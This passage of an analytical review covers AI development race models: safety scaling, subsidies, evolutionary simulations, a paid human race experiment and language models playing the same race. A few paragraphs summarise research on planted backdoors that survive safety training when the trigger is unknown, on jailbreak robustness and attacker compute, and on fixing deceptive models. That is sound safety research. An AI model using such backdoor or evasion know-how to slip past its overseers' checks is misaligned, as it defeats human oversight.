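|---|---|---|
| 21% | Neither deploys unless they draw level, and then they use a weaker version | 4% |
| 18% | The leader deploys a weaker version and the laggard waits, but if they draw level both deploy their most powerful version | 9% |
| 16% | Both always deploy their most powerful version | 17% |

Cutting the technology's own risk from 21 to 16 percent therefore raises the overall risk more than fourfold. Below 17 percent, further cuts do reduce the overall risk, because both states already deploy everything they can. This threshold is the counterpart of the performance boundary. Stafford and colleagues find that states reach it at higher levels of risk when enmity is high, so safety improvements are more likely to help bitter rivals than moderate ones. The jumps are so large partly because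 the states have only a few versions to choose from. I would expect a continuous choice to produce a smoother response, though not necessarily a smaller one.

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* points out that a reasonable developer with diminishing returns to usefulness can put more into safety when capabilities improve. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, by contrast, a shared gain in capability productivity leaves the players' chances of winning unchanged and, if θ is positive, makes their systems harder to keep safe. The difference seems to arise because the prize in the Jensen model depends only on relative performance.

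### How safety scales in practice

Jensen and colleagues assume power laws for both safety and performance. The evidence for performance is much stronger. According to *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), language models' prediction error generally follows power laws in model size, data and computing power. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that there is far less research on safety, and cite two papers in which results on some safety benchmarks improved according to power laws.

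The formula for s suggests a more direct test. To keep s constant, a player must raise its safety spending in proportion to p^(θ/α), and therefore to X_p^(θβ/α). If the exponent θβ/α is below 1, constant safety requires a shrinking share of computing power as systems grow. This condition is equivalent to θ < α/β, so measuring the exponent would also indicate whether cheaper computing power makes identical players safer.

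Canale (2026) estimated an exponent of this kind in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, using data from other researchers who had turned Pythia language models of many sizes into spam filters and then trained them to resist attacks. Canale calculated how much computing power each size needed for defence to keep attacks from succeeding more than 10 percent of the time. This requirement grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters, with a 95 percent interval for the exponent of 0.42 to 0.78. Every Pythia model was trained on the same amount of text, so the computing power used to build it was proportional to N. As a share of that computing power, defence fell from about 0.3 percent for the smallest model to 0.03 percent for the largest.

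With this value, the formula gives a θβ/α of about 0.6, which is in the range where cheaper computing power helps. But the largest of these models had only 2.6 billion parameters, and the smaller ones went through more rounds of training, which probably made the exponent look lower than it is. The training method also mattered, since no model of any size reached the 10 percent target when trained against a weaker attack.

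Canale then ran a pilot on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using the same corrective training at every size.

| Failure to correct | Exponent | Canale's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing false answers | −0.05 | Scaling helps |
| Stating risky dispositions, such as seeking power | 0.48 | Scaling helps |
| Agreeing with the user's stated view | 0.89 | Undetermined |
| A planted backdoor (hidden behaviour set off by a trigger) | None reported | Undetermined |

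The exponent for the two failures in the "scaling helps" rows rose towards 1 among the larger models. Canale proves that this happens when a cost is the sum of several power laws with different exponents. The fastest-growing part eventually dominates, so estimates from small models are too low for large ones. A single α and θ for "safety" may therefore describe a narrow range of sizes reasonably well but mislead outside it.

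The dataset behind the classifier result comes from *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), which found that larger models need fewer examples but more computing power to reach the same robustness. This is compatible with an exponent of 0.60, since the computing power needed can rise in absolute terms while falling as a share of the total.

Howe and colleagues also compared defence with attack. When the defender doubled its computing power, an attacker could keep the same success rate by less than doubling its own, so if both doubled their spending, the attacker gained. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and defence might eventually overtake attack if that trend continued. The formula for s doesn't include an attacker, so it leaves out the possibility that attackers get cheaper computing power too, in which case a developer's odds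 could worsen even when α exceeds θβ.

Developers can also use computing power to automate the safety research itself. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents propose and test training methods against ten failures, including deception and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get harmful requests past a model's safeguards). Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, while Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 an hour. The agents' methods improved the results for all ten failures on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and largely preserved the models' general capabilities.

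This makes it more realistic to treat computing power as the only input to safety, and suggests that some failures can be fixed with little loss of performance. The progress curves don't establish a power law, because they track the best score so far, which can only go up. Chen and colleagues also note that picking the best of roughly 150 noisy scores exaggerates that score. The comparison with people is uneven too, because the 28 human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

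All of these measurements concern failures that researchers can already test for, while the s in the race models covers every way a system could cause a disaster. In Canale's backdoor experiment, training removed the hidden behaviour within 128 to 256 examples when the defender knew the trigger, but the behaviour survived safety training at four of the five model sizes when the defender didn't. A developer could therefore be on the favourable side of α/β for every failure it measures and still get almost no return on safety spending for one it doesn't know about.

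## Computed results: rivals who differ

The rivals so far have mostly been alike, except in their capabilities or the price they pay for computing power. Real developers may also differ in how much safety they get for a given effort, how hard they believe safety is, and how much they would lose in a disaster. Each of these differences affects the risk of disaster in a different way.

### Luck and returns to safety in one formula

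The following example is worked out here and does not come from any of the papers. It keeps the basic game, with two equally capable teams, a logistic contest, and a risk of disaster that comes only from the winner. The one change is that a safety effort of s now avoids disaster with probability

1 − exp(−a·s)

The parameter a measures the returns to safety. At a = 5, each additional 0.14 of effort halves the risk of disaster. At a = 10, each halving takes 0.07.

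Let R stand for exp(−a·s), the risk of disaster if the team wins. A cut of ε in effort adds ε·aR to that risk, which matters only if the team wins, so it costs ε·aR/2 when the teams are level. The cut also raises the chance of winning by ε·m/4, and turning a loss into a win is worth η(1 − R) when both teams make the same effort. The gain and the cost balance when

R/(1 − R) = ηm/(2a)

The left side is the odds of disaster, so halving either decisiveness (m) or enmity (η) reduces the odds as much as doubling the returns to safety. At η = 1, the disaster risks are as follows.

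| Returns to safety a | m = 2.5 | m = 5 | m = 10 | m = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38% | 56% | 71% | 83% |
| 5 | 20% | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| 10 | 11% | 20% | 33% | 50% |

Solving for effort gives s = ln(1 + 2a/(ηm))/a, which falls as a rises. At m = 5, doubling a from 5 to 10 cuts each team's effort from 0.22 to 0.16. The risk still falls from 33 to 20 percent, but it would have fallen to 11 percent if the teams had kept their old effort. Risk compensation cancels 40 percent of the potential reduction in risk. Gan calculated 26 to 34 percent for more productive safety research.

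The trade between luck and returns is fairly general and doesn't require the exponential curve. It holds for level teams whenever the probability of safety depends on the product a·s, because a, m and η then enter the first-order condition only through the ratio ηm/a. It doesn't hold for a breakthrough that gives every team a fixed amount of free safety, which can leave the risk unchanged, as in the earlier example with 0.1.

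The fall in effort is a less general result, because if a simply multiplied the s of the basic game, effort would stay at 2/(ηm) until safety reached its maximum. The exponential curve never allows perfect safety, so some risk remains even when luck dominates, whereas evenly matched teams in the basic game take no risk once m is low enough. The percentages apply only to this functional form, and nobody has measured the value of a for a real developer.

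The two influences are also fairly separate in Gan's scenario. More productive safety research lowers the risk, but removing the contest first still closes 91 to 92 percent of the gap in disaster probability between racing and a common rule.

### When one team gets more safety for its effort

Now suppose the teams have different returns, with η = 1. A team's condition then becomes

odds of disaster if the team wins = m × (its chance of losing) / (its own a)

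The table below gives the equilibria at m = 5. A is the team with the higher returns, except in the first row.

| Returns, A and B | Effort, A and B | A wins | Risk if A wins | Risk if B wins | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 0.22 and 0.22 | 50% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 8 and 2 | 0.20 and 0.26 | 58% | 21% | 59% | 37% |
| 8 and 4 | 0.19 and 0.23 | 55% | 22% | 41% | 30% |
| 16 and 2 | 0.14 and 0.25 | 63% | 10% | 61% | 29% |

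When A's return to safety effort is 8 and B's is 2, A makes less effort than B but is still much safer. Its lower effort also makes it faster, so the safer team wins more often. But B still wins 42 percent of the time, and A's advantage isn't enough to offset the danger when it does. The overall disaster risk is about 0.37, compared with 0.33 if both teams had returns of 5.

The gap nearly disappears in a more decisive race. At m = 20, the risk is 0.68 with returns of 8 and 2, and 0.67 with returns of 5 and 5. The teams choose efforts of only 0.08 and 0.09, so A wins 54 percent of the time, and both teams are dangerous whatever their returns.

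Whether unequal returns increase risk depends on which equal returns they are compared with. Returns of 8 and 2 have the same average as 5 and 5, and the same product as 4 and 4, which is the natural comparison if one team's returns double while the other's halve. At 4 and 4, the risk is 38 percent, slightly higher than at 8 and 2.

Which team's safety research is better to improve also depends on how the improvement is measured. Doubling A's returns from 8 to 16 reduces the overall risk slightly more than doubling B's from 2 to 4. But adding 1 to B's returns cuts the overall risk to 33 percent, while adding 1 to A's cuts it to 35 percent. In every case, the team whose returns stay the same becomes a little less careful, because better returns let its rival go faster. When A's returns double, for example, B's own risk rises from 59 to 61 percent.

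### Being good at safety and thinking it is easy

A team may act as if its returns were high because they are high or because it is mistaken. Suppose A believes that a is 8 and B believes that it is 2, but the true value is the same for both. At η = 1, neither team gains from a rival's safe victory, so each team's effort depends on its beliefs about its own safety and on its rival's speed. The efforts are therefore 0.20 and 0.26, as before, and A still wins 58 percent of the time, but the risk is quite different.

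| True returns | Risk if A wins | Risk if B wins | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 for A, 2 for B | 21% | 59% | 37% |
| 8 for both | 21% | 12% | 17% |
| 5 for both | 37% | 27% | 33% |
| 2 for both | 67% | 59% | 64% |

An observer who saw only the efforts and the winner couldn't tell these four races apart. But A is the safer team in the first row and the more dangerous one in the other three, where confidence leads it to do less than B. If both teams had known the true value in the last row, the risk would have been 56 percent, so A's mistake adds 8 percentage points.

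The difference matters to anyone deciding which team to help. Suppose a government can give one team a head start of 0.2 in capability.

| Source of the difference | No help | Head start for A | Head start for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True returns of 8 and 2 | 37% | 29% | 41% |
| Beliefs of 8 and 2, true returns of 5 | 33% | 31% | 30% |

If A really is better at safety, the head start should go to A, because giving it to B makes the race more dangerous. If A only thinks safety is easy, giving B the head start is slightly better, though either team becomes more careful once it has a lead.

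The same distinction arises in Tan's race between states. A state that thinks its own system is safer than its rival's has an extra reason, the saviour premium, to deploy first. Tan initially just assumes that the states' beliefs differ, but proposes letting each state choose how much to invest in safety research, so that a state that invested more really would have the safer system. That state's belief would then have some basis in fact, but two states that each overrated their own research would still both hurry to deploy first.

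### Whom to subsidise

Jensen and colleagues ask a related question about subsidies for computing power. In their third claim, one player is better than the other only at producing performance (it has a higher B). None of their claims covers a player that gets more safety from the same computing power, so we can't use them to check the head-start example above.

The claim compares a subsidy for the more productive player with the same subsidy for its rival. The answer depends on θ, the percentage by which one percent more performance lowers the odds of safety, and on who can cause a disaster:

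- If every player can cause one, helping the more productive player is worse when θ is low and better when θ is high enough.
- If only the winner can cause one, helping the more productive player is better whenever θ is above −1.

At θ = −1, one percent more performance raises a system's odds of safety by one percent. The second condition therefore fails only if performance helps safety a great deal. Jensen and colleagues don't derive the threshold of −1.

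Their explanation is based on the gap between the players. When θ is low, both are willing to spend on safety even if they are closely matched. Helping the stronger player then mainly pushes the weaker one to spend less on safety, which is dangerous if the weaker one can cause a disaster without winning. When θ is high, closely matched rivals neglect safety, and a wider gap lets the stronger player spend more on it. I suspect this is also why the winner-only version favours the stronger player so often, because a weak player that neglects safety does less harm if it can cause a disaster only by winning.

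The logistic example shows the same pattern. With returns of 5 for both teams, η = 1, m = 5 and one team 0.2 ahead, the disaster risk is 31 percent. Moving the leader another 0.2 ahead lowers the risk to 25 percent, while moving the laggard up by 0.2 brings the teams level and raises it to 33 percent.

The better of two subsidies can still be less safe than no subsidy. Jensen and colleagues plot a case in which one player is twice as productive as the other and the subsidy halves the price of computing power. When θ is high, the safest policy is to subsidise nobody, because cheaper performance makes safety harder to achieve. When θ is moderate, it is best to subsidise only the more productive player. When θ is low, the best policy depends on the other assumptions.

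### Helping the player who worries more

The fourth claim concerns players who are identical except that one believes A, the productivity of safety spending, to be low. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the players' beliefs are far enough apart, Jensen and colleagues find it safer to subsidise this player than its more confident rival. They report that this holds regardless of the other parameters, though they computed only a finite set of cases. It does not hold when every player can cause a disaster.

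In the illustration, the worried player correctly believes that A is 10, while its rival believes it is higher. If the rival's estimate is very high, the rival spends almost nothing on safety, and a subsidy would only help a careless player win. If the estimate is only moderately too high, subsidising the rival can be the safer choice. According to the abstract, helping a player who is only somewhat more safety-conscious often lowers overall safety.

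The unsubsidised player's response explains this result. According to *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a subsidy for the worried player may lead its competitor to take more risk to catch up. If the competitor gets the subsidy instead, the worried player gives up less safety to keep pace than the competitor would have.

A player may also be safety-conscious because it expects to lose more from a disaster, even though it agrees with its rival about how to prevent one. In an appendix, Jensen and colleagues make one player's loss from a disaster twice the other's. When every player can cause a disaster and θ is low, subsidising the player with more to lose is worse than subsidising its rival. At higher θ, either subsidy can be the safer one. In one set of cases, subsidising the player with less to lose is safer at every θ they tried. When they make safety spending ten times as productive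 and performance spending half as productive, subsidising the player with more to lose becomes safer at high θ.

All these players value safety only because a disaster would harm them and take away the prize. Jensen and colleagues note that the argument doesn't apply to a developer that cares only about safety. Such a developer could spend the whole subsidy on safety without putting new competitive pressure on its rival. But a government would have to identify such a developer, and every applicant for a subsidy would have reason to claim to be one.

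### When a disaster costs one side more

Emery-Xu and colleagues consider the race with luck when countries differ in how much they would mind a disaster. They suggest that democracies may mind one more than autocracies do, citing research that democracies take more care to avoid casualties in war. How much each country minds a disaster is drawn at random, independently of its capability. Their Proposition 8 is that the expected safety of the race rises or stays the same as countries, on average, mind a disaster more. This holds in all three information states.

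In the model, the effect comes partly from races between a democracy and an autocracy. The democracy puts less effort into safety than it would against another democracy, because the autocracy skimps on safety.

The basic game can show how large this response is. Suppose a disaster has a payoff of −C_i for team i instead of 0. Rearranging the payoffs shows that the team behaves exactly as if a disaster still paid 0 and its enmity were

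η / (1 + C_i)

Fear of disaster and friendliness towards the rival therefore have the same effect on behaviour. The table gives the equilibria for level teams with η = 0.9 and m = 5, where a careful team has C = 1 and a careless one has C = 0.

| Teams | Careful team's effort | Careless team's effort | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 0.89 | – | 11% |
| One of each | 0.64 | 0.56 | 40% |
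| Both careless | – | 0.44 | 56% |

The careful team lowers its safety effort from 0.89 to 0.64 when its rival is careless. The careless team raises its safety effort from 0.44 to 0.56 when its rival is careful, because a slower rival is less of a threat. The careful team is still the safer of the two, and it wins only 40 percent of the time.

Proposition 8 is about the average cost, but in this example the average isn't enough to predict the risk. Two teams that both have C = 0.5 run a risk of 33 percent, while a careful and a careless team with the same average cost run a risk of 40 percent.

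The link to regime type is much less certain than the mathematical result. A government that cares about casualties in war may not care as much about laboratory accidents, and one can't infer from a government's form how its leaders weigh a disaster against a defeat. The result requires only that the rivals weigh the two differently, so it applies equally well to two companies.

### Unequal stakes and equal recklessness

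A more extreme result is Polborn's, mentioned earlier, that rivals with different stakes all end up equally reckless.

Each player chooses how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. Call this level x. The level that triggers a catastrophe is unknown and the same for everyone. If the highest level that any player chooses is x, the probability of catastrophe is F(x). Otherwise the players compete for a prize, and player i wins with probability

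x_i^m / Σx^m

This is the share form with an exponent, which works like decisiveness. Every player loses 1 in a catastrophe, and winning is worth π_i to player i. A player with π = 0.1 thinks a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good. A player who would accept no extra risk of catastrophe for any prize has π = 0.

The least restrained player determines the probability of catastrophe. A more restrained player can therefore loosen its restrictions to that player's level and improve its chance of winning without adding to the danger. Every player that values the prize at all does this, so in any equilibrium without randomised choices, they all choose the same level of restraint.

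How high that level is depends on the player with the largest π, who has the most to gain from going further. Suppose the probability of catastrophe rises in proportion to x. With two players, the odds of catastrophe in the best equilibrium are

mπ / (4 + 2π)

where π is the larger of the two values. If m = 30 and both players have π = 0.02, the risk is 13 percent. If one of them has π = 0.1 instead, it rises to 42 percent, and the cautious player chooses the same level as the reckless one. Its caution has no effect on the outcome.

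This is the best case. Complete recklessness by everyone is also an equilibrium, because no player can reduce the danger alone and so each may as well compete. Polborn argues that players would naturally coordinate on the least dangerous equilibrium, and that moving in sequence would let them do so. But if the contest is decisive enough, that equilibrium disappears and everyone drops all restrictions, however little they value the prize relative to survival.

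The model's other surprising result, that two players are the most dangerous number, appears weaker than Polborn's graph suggests. The graph uses a condition that ensures only that no player gains from a small increase in x. With ten players, m = 30 and π = 0.1, it gives a risk of 21 percent. But at that level, a player who raised x by a tenth would win 66 percent of the time instead of 10 percent, which would more than offset the added danger. The lowest level of x that no player would gain by changing has a risk of 34 percent, still below the 42 percent for two players. Extra competitors therefore reduce the risk in this case, but only by about a third as much as the graph implies.

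### Whose system causes the disaster

Efforts are equal in one model but not the other because the models differ in whose system can cause the disaster. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, only the winner's system can, so a careful team's restraint still makes the world safer whenever it wins. In Polborn's model, restraint by anyone except the least restrained player makes no difference. The models also use different contest formulas, but these don't explain the difference in efforts.

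The results below change only this assumption in the basic game, so that the lower of the two safety efforts determines the probability of avoiding disaster. The logistic contest, η = 0.9, m = 5 and the careful and careless teams stay the same. The best equilibria are as follows.

| Teams | Risk when only the winner's safety counts | Both teams' effort when the lower effort counts | Risk when the lower effort counts |
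|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 11% | 1.00 | 0% |
| One of each | 40% | 0.49 | 51% |
| Both careless | 56% | 0.49 | 51% |

Two careful teams now reach full safety, because either of them would endanger both by cutting corners. If one team is careless, the race is as dangerous as if both were. When only the winner's safety counts, a race between a careful team and a careless one is more dangerous than a race between two careful teams, but less dangerous than a race between two careless ones.

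In the main version of the model by Jensen and colleagues, the players' risks are independent, so a careful player's spending reduces the total risk whatever its rival does, and players with different stakes still behave differently. Fudenberg and Koh's model is closer to Polborn's, because its hazard depends on the more advanced of the two firms. A firm that is behind adds no danger until it catches up, which helps explain why it always races in their pacing equilibrium.

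Polborn's result also requires that loosening restrictions costs nothing in itself. If a higher x means a larger investment, a player who cares much less about winning may choose a lower x than the others. Polborn expects players to still choose equal levels when they value the prize about equally.

The best assumption for AI depends on the kind of disaster. If one project makes a sudden breakthrough and the others stop, only the winner's safety matters. If several companies run comparable systems built by similar methods, capability may become dangerous at about the same level for all of them, as Polborn assumes. If disasters come from separate accidents or leaks, treating the risks as independent seems more accurate.

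What a third party should do depends on whose safety counts. In the mixed race, suppose a campaign persuades the careful team to treat a disaster as three times as bad, raising its C from 1 to 3. When only the winner's safety counts, the risk falls from 40 to 26 percent. When the lower effort counts, the risk stays at 51 percent, and only a change in the careless team can reduce it.

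## Evidence from simulated populations and experiments

The models so far assume that each team works out its best response. Evolutionary game theory assumes much less reasoning. Each member of a population follows a strategy and tends to copy members who are doing better, and researchers look at which strategies spread. When a game has several equilibria, this approach can also indicate which one a population would reach.

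### How strategies spread by imitation

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of 100 developers who race in pairs. A developer that always chooses SAFE pays a cost in every round and needs W rounds to finish. One that always chooses UNSAFE avoids this cost and works s times as fast, but with probability p_r a setback destroys everything it has earned. A third strategy starts with SAFE and then copies the rival's last move. The first developer to finish wins a prize B, and the two also share some market income each round in proportion to their speed.

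Now and then, a developer with average payoff f_A compares itself with another whose payoff is f_B, and copies the other's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(f_B − f_A)))

This is the logistic formula again, with β as the strength of imitation. At β = 0.1, a developer has a 73 percent chance of copying another that earns 10 more per round. Developers also occasionally try a strategy at random. If they do this rarely enough, each new strategy either dies out or spreads to every developer before the next one appears.

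To take over a population, a strategy has to do well at every stage from rare to common. When two strategies compete in a large population, the one that earns more against an even mix of both is therefore more likely to replace the other. Game theorists call this strategy risk-dominant.

In a short race, the prize is worth far more than the income from each round. Two safe developers average B/2W per round each, and a safe developer facing an unsafe one gets almost nothing. If it avoids a setback, an unsafe developer averages sB/W against a safe rival and sB/2W against another unsafe one. Safety therefore spreads when

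B/2W > (1 − p_r) · (sB/W + sB/2W), or p_r > 1 − 1/(3s)

With s = 1.5, the threshold is a p_r of 78 percent. Everyone developing unsafely is a Nash equilibrium at almost any p_r, because a developer that switches to safe development alone loses the race. Everyone developing safely is also an equilibrium when p_r is above 67 percent. Imitation usually leads to the unsafe equilibrium when p_r is below the threshold and to the safe one when it is above.

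### When risk-taking is better for the developers

Han and colleagues call unsafe development socially better when a population of unsafe developers earns more on average than a population of safe ones. In a short race, this happens when p_r is below 1 − 1/s, or 33 percent at s = 1.5. When p_r is between 33 and 78 percent, imitation leads to unsafe development although everyone would earn more by being safe. They recommend regulation to enforce safety only in this range. With five developers in each race instead of two, the upper limit of the range rises from 78 to 94 percent, since a single unsafe developer is enough to beat all the safe ones.

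In a long race, the prize is too distant to matter, so the income from each round determines which strategy does better. Two safe developers earn 1 each per round, and two unsafe ones earn 2 each if they avoid a setback, so the expected incomes are equal when the risk of a setback is 50 percent. The thresholds also depend on detection, because an unsafe developer who is caught earns nothing in that round and a safe rival takes the whole market.

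| Risk of a setback above which … | Short race | Long race, no detection | Long race, detection in half of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal safety pays developers more | 33% | 50% | 33% |
| Always choosing SAFE beats always choosing UNSAFE | 78% | 64% | Any risk |
| Copying the rival beats always choosing UNSAFE | 78% | 25% | 17% |

In long races, safe strategies can spread even when the risk of disaster is so low that the developers would earn more by being unsafe. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should sometimes encourage risk-taking in these cases, for example by reducing monitoring.

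Part of this conclusion depends on a questionable payoff. Against an unsafe rival, the copying strategy develops unsafely in every round after the first, yet the formula for its payoff includes no risk of a setback. That makes sense only if losing the race removes the risk. If the copying strategy faced the same risk as its rival, the last two thresholds in the bottom row would become 50 and 33 percent, the same values at which safety starts to give developers a higher payoff. Detection would then be the only reason left to encourage risk-taking.

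"Socially" also has a narrow meaning here, because the average includes only the developers' payoffs. Suppose each setback in a long race without detection harms outsiders nine times as much as it harms the developer. Universal safety then becomes better for developers and outsiders combined once the risk exceeds 5 percent, compared with 50 percent when only developers are counted.

In short races, unsafe development has an advantage because it is faster. Two unsafe developers share the same prize as two safe ones but reach it in two thirds of the time, so they earn more per round. Earnings per round are a suitable measure for companies that go straight on to another race. If the prize can be won only once and nobody minds waiting, safety is better at almost any level of risk.

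### Unequal positions in a network

In the population above, any developer can meet any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead places about a thousand developers on networks, where each races against and imitates only its neighbours. The paper omits the copying strategy.

The results barely change on a square grid, where everyone has four neighbours, but they change considerably on scale-free networks, where most developers have a few links and a few hubs have very many. In short races on these networks, unsafe development becomes much less common where everyone would get a higher payoff from safety. In long races, unsafe development becomes more common where it gives developers a higher payoff, and sometimes also where it doesn't.

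A likely reason for the result in short races is that neighbours copy a successful hub. In a short race with s = 1.5, p_r = 0.5 and a prize worth 100 per round, a hub with 40 safe neighbours averages about 2,000 a round if it is safe and 3,000 if it is unsafe. Once its neighbours have copied it, the safe hub still averages 2,000 but the unsafe hub averages only 1,500, so the unsafe strategy becomes less attractive to copy.

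Cimpeanu and colleagues also make some developers always act safely, starting with the best connected. In long races, doing this to the best-connected developer alone usually leads the whole population to act safely, even when the developers would earn more by taking risks. They suggest that regulators could therefore focus on a few influential companies.

The effect depends on adding up a developer's payoffs from all its races. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divide the total by the number of neighbours, the results resemble those for a uniform population. The effect therefore requires hubs to profit from having many rivals, which seems plausible for a company that sells in many markets. The result is harder to apply to a handful of leading AI laboratories that all compete with one another, because a fully connected network has no hubs.

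### A race between paid participants

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tests how people behave in a similar race. The researchers recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific between June 2024 and July 2025, and 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test. Each participant played a company in one race against one anonymous rival.

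In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same moment. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. The choices also earned points:

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

Unsafe therefore earned 1.4 points more than Safe whatever the rival did. As in the random ending described earlier, the race had a 20 percent chance of stopping after round five and after each later round. The instructions mistakenly gave the average length as ten rounds instead of nine. The player with more steps won 100 points, and tied players got 50 each.

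Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which destroyed all their points from the race. The risk was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the treatment. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who chose Unsafe in three of nine rounds had a 20 percent risk.

The stakes were small, with a 100-point prize worth £2 on top of a fixed payment of £2 for about 20 minutes. A setback didn't affect the rival's earnings, so the experiment measures how far people will gamble with their own winnings to beat someone, not whether they would endanger others. It also can't test the effects of luck in the contest, hidden capabilities or unequal returns to safety, because the players started level, saw each other's progress and faced the same rules, and the player with more steps always won. They were uncertain only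 about the rival's next move, which round would be the last and whether a setback would occur.

### What equilibrium predicts

Suppose first that each player must be always Safe or always Unsafe. Over an average race, its expected points are as follows.

| Player and rival | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe against Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
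| Safe against Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe against Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

The thresholds of about 52 and 92 percent given earlier follow from these payoffs. If p is the maximum risk, an Unsafe player's expected score against a Safe rival is 121.6 · (1 − p) points, which falls to the 59 points of mutual Safe play when p is 0.515. Against an Unsafe rival, the expected score is 68 · (1 − p), which falls to the 5.4 points for switching to Safe when p is 0.921. The 10 percent treatment therefore has only the Unsafe equilibrium, while the other two treatments have both Safe and Unsafe equilibria.

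If a single setback had wiped out both players' points, the second threshold would have disappeared. Switching to Safe would not have protected a player from its rival's setback, so mutual Unsafe play would have been an equilibrium at any p below 1.

Always playing Safe is not an equilibrium in any of the three treatments once the analysis includes two strategies that respond to the rival by copying its last move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. In a nine-round race against an always-Safe rival, a player can choose Unsafe once, stay half a step ahead and win with a setback risk of only 10 percent, even in the 90 percent treatment. The player's expected score is then about 99 points instead of 59.

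At 10 and 60 percent, all equilibria among the four strategies lead both players to play Unsafe constantly. At 90 percent, the only equilibrium is for both to start with Safe and copy each other, so both stay Safe. Against a rival that always plays Unsafe, a player who starts with Safe and copies is always half a step behind. It loses the prize but never faces a setback, and its 16.6 points exceed the 6.8 it would expect from a tie.

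### What people did

From the second round onwards, participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time in the 10 percent treatment and 56 percent in each of the other two. An imitation model with the same four strategies and strong selection predicts 99 percent in the 10 percent treatment, and 98 and 2 percent in the other two. The model therefore predicts a large drop between two treatments in which participants chose Unsafe equally often.

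Individual rates of Unsafe play were spread over almost the whole range, so many participants chose neither Safe nor Unsafe consistently. The average of 56 percent therefore did not come only from some pairs settling on Safe and others on Unsafe, as the two equilibria of the simpler game would suggest, though rivals' rates did tend to rise and fall together.

The researchers had registered the comparison between 60 and 90 percent in advance. The difference was 0.03 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval of roughly −0.28 to 0.23, so a modest effect in either direction is still possible. They added the 10 percent treatment after seeing that people were not behaving as predicted. Unsafe play was about a third of a standard deviation higher in that treatment, which is just significant at the 5 percent level after correction for multiple comparisons.

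The effect of the maximum risk is no longer significant in a regression that allows for two problems with that comparison. The test treats the two players in a pair as independent, although they reacted to each other. The groups also had different shares of South Africans, who made up 69 percent of participants in the 10 percent treatment, 23 percent in the 60 percent treatment and 43 percent in the 90 percent treatment.

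The remaining results come from analyses the researchers had not planned in advance. The table uses two of their regressions to show how the odds of choosing Unsafe varied with what had just happened. The first regression pools all the pairs, and the second gives each pair its own baseline. A value of 2 means the odds doubled. The 95 percent intervals are calculated from the reported standard errors.

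| Situation | All pairs pooled | Separate baseline for each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Rival just chose Unsafe, after own Safe move | 1.9 (1.3 to 2.8) | 1.3 (1.0 to 1.8) |
| One step further behind, after both chose Safe | 1.3 (0.9 to 1.7) | 1.3 (1.0 to 1.8) |
| Player just chose Unsafe, after rival's Safe move | 0.8 (0.6 to 1.2) | 0.5 (0.4 to 0.7) |

The clearest pattern is that people tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had. The estimated odds ratio of 1.9 would raise a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65 percent. This is consistent with the copying strategies in the four-strategy game. But the estimate is smaller and narrowly misses statistical significance in the regression that gives each pair its own baseline, so some of the effect probably reflects differences between pairs rather than reactions to the rival's move. The results of the two regressions differ even more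 on whether players were less likely to choose Unsafe after choosing it themselves.

The evidence that players who fall behind are more likely to choose Unsafe, the effect that gives the study its title, is weaker. The effect just reaches significance when the pooled regression also includes each player's first move (p = 0.048), but not otherwise (p = 0.113). It also applies only after both players chose Safe. After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimate is reversed, with players who were further ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. Averaged over all situations, race position made no clear difference.

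Even a robust effect could be explained without fear of losing. Only winners and tied players could suffer a setback, so a player too far behind to catch up could take the extra 1.4 points in every round at no risk. The effect is in the same direction as in the basic game, where a player known to be behind takes less care than the leader, but in that game a disaster would hurt the trailing player too.

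Participants' attitudes to risk, as measured before the race, did not predict how often they played Unsafe. Each participant had chosen one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70.

Lowering β from 2 to 0.01 brings the imitation model closer to the data. At that value, a player copies someone who earns 50 points more only 62 percent of the time, so the fit improves largely because imitation becomes close to random. The experiment also doesn't test imitation directly, because each participant played one race and never saw how the rest of the population was doing.

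### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* reports how language models played this race. The Anh Han is an author of this study, the human experiment and both simulation studies, so its evidence isn't fully independent of theirs.

The main comparison covers seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, most of them the smaller, cheaper versions. Each model ran 30 races against a copy of itself. Before each move, the prompt gave the round, the maximum risk, both players' progress and the previous moves. The model answered Safe or Unsafe, and ordinary software kept the score.

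The table gives the share of Unsafe choices for the five models with published rates at each level of risk.

| Player | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation model, strong selection | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
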